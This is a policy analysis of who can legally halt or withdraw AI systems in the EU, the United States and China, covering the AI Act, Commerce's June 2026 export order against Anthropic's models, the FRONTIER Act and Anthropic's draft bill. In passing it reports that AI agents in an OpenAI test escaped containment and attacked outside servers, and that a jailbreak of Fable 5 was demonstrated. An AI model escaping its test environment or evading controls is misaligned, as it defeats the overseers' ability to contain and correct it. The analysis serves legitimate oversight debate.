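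A badly designed safe harbour could make this silence worse by letting a developer report a breach in confidence and gain legal protection without telling the victim. Legislators could prevent that by protecting only developers that have also told the victim.

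## Who can halt an AI system in the EU?

The EU AI Act can give a role in halting an AI system to the people who oversee it, the companies that use or make it, national authorities and the European Commission. In December 2026 only the authorities' powers apply, because legislators postponed the companies' duties along with the other rules on high-risk systems. The Commission can already ask a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, and fine it for refusing, but does not appear to have restricted any model so far.

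| Who acts | Provision | Trigger | Time limit | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person overseeing a high-risk system | Article 14 | The person decides to interrupt the system | None | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Article 26 | Reason to think that normal use may present a risk | Must suspend use, and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay | December 2027 or August 2028 |
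| Provider of a high-risk system | Article 20 | Reason to think that the system breaks the Act | Immediately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Market surveillance authority | Article 79 | An evaluation finds that a risky system breaks the Act | The company has at most 15 working days to comply | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission, for general-purpose models | Article 93 | A measure is "necessary and appropriate" | None | 2 August 2026 |
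| Commission, for general-purpose models in urgent cases | Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5(3) | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act | None | 10 August 2026 |

### Stopping a system from inside a company

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they run. Where appropriate, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. An abrupt stop can be dangerous. If a nurse halts a hospital's triage software, for example, the list of waiting patients should stay on the screen so that staff can take over.

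Article 26 requires the hospital, as the deployer, to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the hospital has reason to think that the software may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use. It does not need proof or a regulator's permission. The suspension does not stop other hospitals from using the same product.

The provider can halt a system for all its customers. If it has reason to think its system breaks the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. Withdrawal prevents further supply, while recall means getting the system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The provider makes the first judgement about whether its own system breaks the Act and chooses the measure, so a company that wants to keep selling may settle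 for a software patch.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed all three articles, and even once the articles apply, they will leave many agents uncovered. The freight agent from the start of this report books cargo, which is not a listed high-risk use, so the Act will not require it to have a stop button.

The three articles do not cover general-purpose models either. But developers that have signed the Code of Practice commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable.

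### How a national authority removes a dangerous system

A market surveillance authority can act without an incident report. Under Article 79, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, it must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to believe that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds that the system breaks the Act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The company has at most 15 working days to comply, or less if the product's own safety law sets a shorter period. The Act sets no deadline for the evaluation.

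A company must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. If it does not take adequate action in time, the authority must ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system, but only on its national market.

Article 82 also lets the authority require the company to remove the risk from a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

Article 73 requires authorities to act within seven days of a serious incident report, and refers to the EU's general regulation on market surveillance for the measures to take. That regulation requires authorities to withdraw or recall a product that poses a serious risk if nothing else would remove the risk. But it also normally gives a company at least ten working days to present its case before an authority issues an order. An authority that wants to order a withdrawal within the seven days therefore has to use the exception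 for urgent cases, which lets it act first and hear the company afterwards.

Article 79 already applies, but for now authorities can use it against few systems. A recital reproduced by Springlex, a website that republishes EU law, limits the procedure to three groups:

- high-risk systems that present a risk;
- systems that companies sell or use in breach of the Act's bans;
- systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk.

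No systems fall into the first group until the high-risk rules start, which leaves the other two groups for now. One of the bans, in force only since 2 December 2026, prohibits companies from selling systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A national authority could already use Article 79 to remove such an app from its market.

### When other countries or the Commission object

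A national ban on an AI system takes effect before the rest of the EU has agreed to it. The authority that imposed the ban must notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If none of them objects, EU law treats the ban as justified, and the other national authorities must restrict the system in their own markets.

If another country objects, or the Commission believes that the ban breaks EU law, the Commission consults the national authority and the company. *Article 81* gives the Commission six months from the original notification to decide whether to uphold the ban. If it does, all member states must take similar action. Otherwise, the country that imposed the ban must lift it.

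For banned practices the periods are shorter, with 30 days to object and 60 days for the Commission to decide. Suppose Spain bans an image app on 10 December and notifies the Commission the same day. If Ireland objects, the app could remain available there until early February, although Spain's own ban would stay in force during that time. For a high-risk system, the wait could last until June.

This procedure protects companies from 27 different national decisions on the same product, but a contested ban may take half a year to reach other member states.

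### Systems that the AI Office supervises

When the AI Office supervises a system because one corporate group made both the system and its model, it has the powers of a market surveillance authority and the same seven-day limit after a serious incident report. Before removing a system from a national market, the Office must notify that country's authority but does not have to wait for a reply.

A national authority that suspects a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Suppose a company built a popular assistant on its own model, and the assistant started giving dangerous instructions. A Portuguese authority could not ban it under the AI Act. It would have to send the Office a request, and the Office could lawfully take the full four months to answer.

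The AI Office can fine a company that ignores an order up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to comply. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is up to about €2.7 million a day if based on turnover.

### The Commission's path for general-purpose models

National authorities cannot withdraw a general-purpose model under the AI Act, because the Commission alone supervises those models. Its usual path has three steps.

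Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the documents the Act requires developers to keep and for any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission sets the deadline. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before the request is sent.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Act's scientific panel can prompt a test by issuing an alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the source code, the weights and the servers that host the model, and for the means to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The European Commission can also have the developer switch off any logging of its access,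 so that the company cannot see what the Commission is testing.

**Request measures (Article 93).** The European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to ask the developer to do any of the following, where "necessary and appropriate":

- comply with the general duties on model developers, such as keeping technical documentation;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about one;
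- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Article 93 requires the Commission to evaluate a model only before requesting measures to reduce a systemic risk. Read literally, it lets the Commission request a model's withdrawal without first evaluating it or even asking for documents. A developer could argue in court that such a drastic step was not "necessary and appropriate" without testing, and would have a reasonable case unless the incident itself made the danger obvious.

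The developer can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. After an escape like the one in July, a developer might promise to isolate its tests more strictly in exchange for keeping its model on sale.

### What makes a request enforceable

A developer that refuses a request under Article 93 can be fined. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

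The same maximum applies to breaches of the Act's duties on models, false or incomplete answers to an information request, and refusal to give access for an evaluation. In each case the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The draft regulation allowed 14 days. CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct. Steps such as an information request restart that period, up to a total of ten years.

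Article 101 does not provide for daily penalties. If a model earned a developer more in the EU than the fine, the developer could pay and keep offering the model, at least until the Commission brought another case. The Commission can use daily penalties to press a company to withdraw a chatbot, but not to withdraw the model underneath it. Those penalties would take 219 days to add up to the maximum fine under Article 101, but they keep growing until the company obeys.

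### Urgent interim measures

In an emergency, the Commission can act before completing these steps. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must have grounds for urgency, such as a risk of serious damage to health or safety, and a *prima facie* finding, based on an initial review of the evidence, that the developer has broken the Act.

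The Commission can issue an interim order only if there is an apparent breach. A developer might follow every rule and still lose control of a model because its agents found a flaw that nobody knew about. The Commission would then have no basis for an interim order, however urgent the danger, but it could still request a withdrawal under Article 93, which does not require a breach.

CCIA Europe argued that the interim power is unlawful. In its view, EU law allows such orders against AI systems but not against models, and an implementing regulation cannot add powers that are not in the Act. It also warned that removing a model could disrupt the many products built on it and might be technically unworkable for open-source models. It asked the Commission to delete the clause, or at least to add a right to be heard and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission kept the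 clause without either addition.

The argument about powers is serious. The implementing regulation rests on two provisions of the Act that let the Commission set detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that lead to fines, and an order to remove a model arguably falls under neither. The complaint about hearings is weaker, because a recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page extends the procedural rights in the market surveillance regulation to model developers. Those rights should include a hearing before the order or, in urgent cases, soon after it.

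It is also unclear what happens if a developer disobeys an interim order. The listed grounds for a fine include ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 but do not mention interim measures. The Commission could avoid the problem by requesting the same restriction under Article 93, or by fining the developer for the underlying breach.

### Whether the Commission has restricted a model

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for 126 days, but its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic were still at the first step, the information requests that Stanciuc describes. There is no public sign of a request under Article 93, an interim measure or a fine against any other developer, though officials may have obtained changes in private talks.

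Regulators may find it harder to act against some older models. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that full enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025.

### The shortest route from a report to a withdrawal

The table below counts only the waiting periods the law imposes, starting when the authority receives a report. It assumes that the high-risk rules apply and that the authority demands immediate compliance.

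| Track | Urgent case | Ordinary case | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk system, national authority | Same day | 14 days | The authority bans the system in its own country |
| System supervised by the AI Office | Same day | 14 days | Daily penalties and fines |
| General-purpose model, Commission | Same day | 14 days | A fine, at least 21 days after preliminary findings |

In theory, the urgent routes can take no time, because the law sets a maximum for some steps but no minimum. An ordinary case takes 14 days because of the ten working days for the company's hearing. If a national authority also allowed the full 15 working days for compliance, the model would be withdrawn on day 35. A developer that refused to withdraw its model on day 14 could be fined after about five weeks, with the model still on sale.

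In practice, the delay comes from finding out what happened. If the Commission gave a developer two weeks to send documents, tested the model for four weeks and then held a two-week hearing, it would request the model's withdrawal after eight weeks. Even that would be fast compared with the current inquiries.

A company can challenge a Commission order before the EU's courts, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

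### What keeps running after a withdrawal

A developer can withdraw a model from the EU market without switching it off. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* quotes the Act's definition of making a model available, which covers supply "for distribution or use on the Union market". A developer in California could comply by blocking European customers and keep running the same model on the same servers for everyone else.

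The developer could also keep using the model internally. If the Commission had ordered OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol during the July break-in, customers in Paris would have lost access. The order would not have stopped the agents from attacking a server in Paris, because they were running inside OpenAI's own test. The internal research model behind most of the attack was not on sale anywhere, so it could not be withdrawn from the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research or development before their release, so the Commission might not even have the power to evaluate such a model.

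A request to reduce a systemic risk could have a wider effect than a withdrawal. If the Commission asked a developer to isolate its tests properly, the developer would have to change how it runs the model, wherever its servers are. But the Commission would need to evaluate the model first, and it would depend on the developer to make the change, because EU officials have no authority to enter a data centre in Texas and turn off the machines.

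## Who can halt an AI system in the United States?

No federal statute expressly lets an official halt an AI model because it is dangerous. But on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models within hours. A bill before Congress would create a dedicated shutdown power, and Anthropic has circulated a rival draft that would leave the decision to a court. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to switch them off. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and no US law appears to have imposed that requirement since.

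### The shutdown clause in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with some modified versions. Before training one, a developer would have needed the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy and modified version of the model under its control. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions in which it would do this. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a model.

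Under SB 1047, the developer, not a state official, would have decided when to shut down a model, although the Attorney General could have sued and asked a court for an injunction. The bill was mainly about making sure a model could be halted, without which an official's order to halt it could not be carried out.

Developers of open models objected to an early version of the clause that covered copies outside their control, because they cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, responded by limiting it to copies under the developer's control, so a "full" shutdown of an open model could leave thousands of copies running. Some critics still objected, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who argued in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared that someone might turn it off. An abrupt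 stop could also hurt people who relied on the model, so the final text required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He did not single out the shutdown clause.

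Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. It kept the computing threshold, written safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but dropped the shutdown clause and the duties on computing clusters. Large developers must publish a safety framework, but it need not include a way to turn the model off. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul's amendments removed the ban. Illinois's SB 315 broadly follows California's law and does not appear to contain a shutdown duty.

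A state attorney general can still sue a developer under ordinary state law, as California's has sued OpenAI, and can generally ask the judge for an injunction. But the attorney general needs enough evidence to persuade the judge, and no state court is known to have halted a frontier model this way.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it removed both models for everyone.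 ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), last updated shortly after midnight, reported the withdrawal less than seven hours after the letter arrived.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to the export controls. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or pull the model. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official likewise blames the company's reaction to the government's concerns.

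Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly.

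These accounts are partly compatible. Fixing flaws in code is routine work for defenders, but a list of those flaws is also useful to attackers. The dispute is about how much Fable 5 added to what attackers could already do, and the government did not publish the evidence that would settle it. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber abilities, which makes it harder to believe that technical danger was the only reason for the order. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

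Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and the models were available again by 1 July. Three weeks later, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) still found no standard federal process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies for any problems found. The case showed other developers that Commerce was willing to act, but not how serious a jailbreak had to be before it would.

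### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. Its letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells a named company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. These notices take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

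Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One is a regulation about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered all foreign citizens except lawful US residents, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

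Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the weights of Fable 5 would probably count. A customer, however, sends questions and receives answers without seeing the weights or source code. Commerce has said in the past that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

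Commerce could reply that access to a model is close to possession of it, because a rival can train its own model on enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review cites a precedent that counts against this argument. The rule on deemed exports does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If object code is not an export despite that possibility, it is hard to see why access to a model should be one just because the model could be copied.

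Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible and suggests another legal basis. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might itself be an export. But the letter restricted the two models as a whole, without identifying any kind of answer. He also points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered it.

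The objections are strong when applied to ordinary customers but weak when applied to foreign staff who could handle the weights. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. Future challengers will also struggle, because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies in court. They would have to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

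Export controls are also an odd fit for a shutdown power because the order did not forbid Anthropic from running either model. If the company had been able to check every user's citizenship, Americans could have kept using both, and its American staff could have run them internally throughout. The order shut both models down worldwide only because Anthropic had no way to comply more narrowly. It would not have stopped an agent that misbehaved inside an American laboratory with only American staff, unless the agent or its weights crossed a border.

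### The voluntary framework and the argument that it is licensing

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order asks developers to let the government examine a new model for 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Officials use a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The order did not define that term and gave agencies until 1 August to work out the details.

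Participation is voluntary. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security adds that the order cites no statute that could support such a requirement, so courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose one.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), by a policy consultant, calls the framework secretive. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, lists some of the things outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early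 November.

Conner's Lawfare article describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system. He had set out the reasoning in August, in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounts to licensing, he argues, but the steps add up:

1. On 2 June the executive order asked developers to submit models before release.
2. On 12 June Commerce showed what could happen to a company that fell out with the government over a model.
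3. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said that it did so at the government's request.
4. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

OpenAI could lawfully have refused. No statute required it to wait, and nobody has shown that officials threatened it with an export order. In that sense the system is not licensing, but Conner's argument is persuasive as a description of how a developer has to behave. A company that had just watched a competitor lose its best products for 18 days would be reckless to treat the next request as optional. It would also lack the published criteria, decision deadline and right to appeal that a real licence applicant normally has. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the arrangement the worst version of a licensing regime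 because it is arbitrary and acts after the fact.

Conner accepts that the June action may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He worries more about favouritism, since a government with unpublished rules could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's.

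A review before release also has limits. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the day after the reported approval, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face that week were running inside the company's own tests. Delaying the public launch another month would not have stopped those tests.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace these improvised tools with a dedicated power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

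The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is present or impending. It uses the same threshold of harm as California's SB 53 and lists similar kinds of conduct, but adds help in making a cyber weapon.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of order:

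- **A provisional order** needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close for that. The order expires after 45 days.
- **A final order** needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.

Either order takes effect as soon as the government serves it on the developer. It can apply to training and internal use as well as public release, so it could have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. By default it also applies to modified versions of the model, so a developer can't avoid it by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

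The Secretary could restrict a model without shutting it down. An order could limit particular users, uses or means of access, or apply only while certain safeguards were missing. In the June dispute, officials could have required Anthropic to block the disputed kind of request and left the rest of the service running. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger.

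A developer could demand a fast administrative hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal court in Washington, D.C. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and deliberate violations would be crimes. The bill would make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer send a letter like the one in June on those grounds, though it could perhaps still send one citing a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

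The bill's reporting rules are stricter than California's. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to report it to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

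The FRONTIER Act's larger change is to drop SB 53's condition that stolen weights and loss of control count as incidents only if someone dies or is hurt. The July break-in would therefore probably have qualified as a loss of control, although the bill does not define the phrase. OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 23 July, two days before the deadline in the EU's Code of Practice.

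The bill would also require the biggest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. If the assessor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours.

In exchange, states would lose most of their power over frontier safety. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute the bill is meant to displace. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers that fail to file them, and general state laws would remain in force.

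### The draft that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft had gone to a small number of offices and did not include everything the company would like to see in law, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

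The threshold of harm again matches California's. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

Anthropic's bill differs most sharply from the FRONTIER Act in leaving the decision to a federal judge. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), Commerce could not issue an order itself. It would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

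The reporting clause that Politico described applies to evaluators. They would register with Commerce, and the developers they evaluate could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of the end of the assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the assessor reaches its conclusion. If an evaluator noticed a serious danger in the first week of a two-month assessment, Anthropic's wording would apparently let it wait until the assessment was over to report it.

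Critics also questioned the evaluators' independence. Hashim reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them, so developers could choose the least demanding one. But he says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI systems that do AI research.

The draft would restrict states more than its rival would. Besides displacing the three state statutes, it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a model. After the backlash, Cimino said that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it (see also Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety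 backlash*).

| | Export order of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Lifted on 30 June 2026 | Bill in committee | Unofficial draft, under revision |
| Trigger | A national security concern that the letter did not specify | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Much the same harm, from a shorter list of causes |
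| Who decides | Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce | Federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| What the government must show | Nothing in public | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding that it must defend at a hearing | A detailed case that persuades a judge who owes Commerce no deference |
| When it takes effect | On receipt | On service | When the court grants the order |
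| Effect on state law | None | Displaces state rules on frontier safety, but keeps general laws | Displaces the same rules and bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

### Fast orders and fair hearings

The June order shows how quickly an executive can act when nobody else has to agree. The public still cannot tell whether Sacks or Anthropic was right about the jailbreak. If Sacks was right, seven hours was a good result, and a court might have taken longer. If Anthropic was right, officials took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, by the company's count, because of a weakness that its competitors shared.

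The written tests in the two proposals would at least have made both sides argue openly, from evidence about what Fable 5 could do. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have had to connect one jailbreak to a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and Anthropic would have argued that GPT-5.5 already offered such help. The Secretary could have answered with another clause, which disregards public information only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". Reasonable lawyers could disagree about who would win.

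After June, it is easy to see why Anthropic prefers a judge. In its statement, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Hashim reads the draft as an attempt by a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch" to protect itself. A judge with no stake in the Pentagon's quarrel would have been a safeguard against such treatment.

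A court can also act quickly. In ordinary federal cases, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, and in an emergency can do so before hearing the other side. Most of the delay would come from preparing the evidence, because Commerce would have to build a technical case about a model it did not make and could not simply hand the judge an evaluator's report. The balancing test that Calvin criticizes adds to the problem, because the draft tells the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but does not mention the harm from leaving it running. Commerce would raise the harm from leaving it running anyway, since that is the basis of the petition, but a developer could argue that Congress deliberately weighted the test against blocking models.

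A mistaken shutdown is also easier to undo than a failure to shut down a dangerous model. Customers got Fable 5 back after 18 days, but if a model were about to help cause a mass-casualty attack, a correct judgment a week late would do very little good. That is a good reason to let an official act first, provided that the order expires soon and a judge can review it quickly. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this than Anthropic's draft does.

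A weakness of the bill is its provisional order, which would let the Secretary keep a model offline for 45 days on a preliminary determination, two and a half times as long as the June withdrawal. The Secretary must consult the new under secretary for AI security but need not follow the advice. An administration that wanted to punish a company could do a lot of damage in that time, and OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 suggests that other developers would change their behaviour without being ordered to. A shorter first period, extendable only with a judge's approval, would reduce that danger and still let the Secretary act immediately.

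Neither proposal would help much with an event like the Hugging Face break-in, which caused harm far below that scale. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have received a report within days and could have ordered a special assessment of a developer as large as OpenAI. To suspend the model, they would have had to argue that another escape was imminent and could be catastrophic.

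## Who can halt an AI system in China?

Chinese regulators can keep an AI service off the market, suspend it or close it without a court order. These powers mostly cover services offered to the public. No Chinese law expressly lets officials halt a model because it has escaped human control, and it is unclear how far their powers extend to models that a company uses only internally.

The table runs from routine powers to exceptional ones. "Interim Measures" means the 2023 rules on generative AI services.

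| Power | Provision | Trigger | Does it reach a model used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold or revoke a filing | Interim Measures, Article 17 | A public service could influence opinion or mobilise people | No |
| Suspend a service | Interim Measures, Article 21 | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | No |
| Block a foreign service | Interim Measures, Article 20 | The service breaks Chinese rules | No |
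| Suspend business, close websites or apps, revoke licences | Cybersecurity Law, Article 69 | The operator fails to stop prohibited content, and refuses to correct this or the case is serious | Rarely |
| Summon the head of the company and demand changes | Cybersecurity Law, Article 58 | A network poses a fairly significant risk, or an incident has occurred | Probably |
| Require technical measures | Cybersecurity Law, Article 57 | A cybersecurity incident has occurred | Probably |
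| Restrict network traffic in a region | Cybersecurity Law, Article 60 | National security, public order or a major emergency | Only by cutting its connections |

### Filing and registration

Article 17 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which includes most public chatbots. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, a developer files its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, through the provincial office, before launch. A company that builds an app on a model already on file usually only has to register the app with that office.

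In practice, the CAC treats the filing of a generative model as an approval, so a developer whose application stalls has to postpone its launch. Officials can also revoke a filing obtained with false information. On paper, a filing is weaker than a licence, because Article 17 does not expressly let officials refuse a filing and the older algorithm rules it refers to let a company file within ten working days after launch.

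Filing is a weak check on how a model behaves when it acts on its own. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which guides the filing assessments, mainly covers training data and unlawful answers, though it also asks developers to assess the security of their hardware and software supply chain. In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails, according to the state media report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央广网, 2026). A model could therefore answer every test question acceptably and still break out of a test environment when running as an agent.

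Article 19 lets officials inspect a service after launch. The provider must explain its training data and algorithms on request and give the inspectors technical help.

### Suspending or blocking a service

The provider has to act first. Article 14 requires it to stop illegal output and to restrict or cut off anyone who uses its service to break the law.

Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, officials punish a provider's violations with the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. If those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning or order a correction by a set date. They must order the service suspended if the provider refuses to make the correction or "the circumstances are serious", so they can skip the correction period in a case they consider serious. The Interim Measures don't define "serious" or limit how long a suspension lasts.

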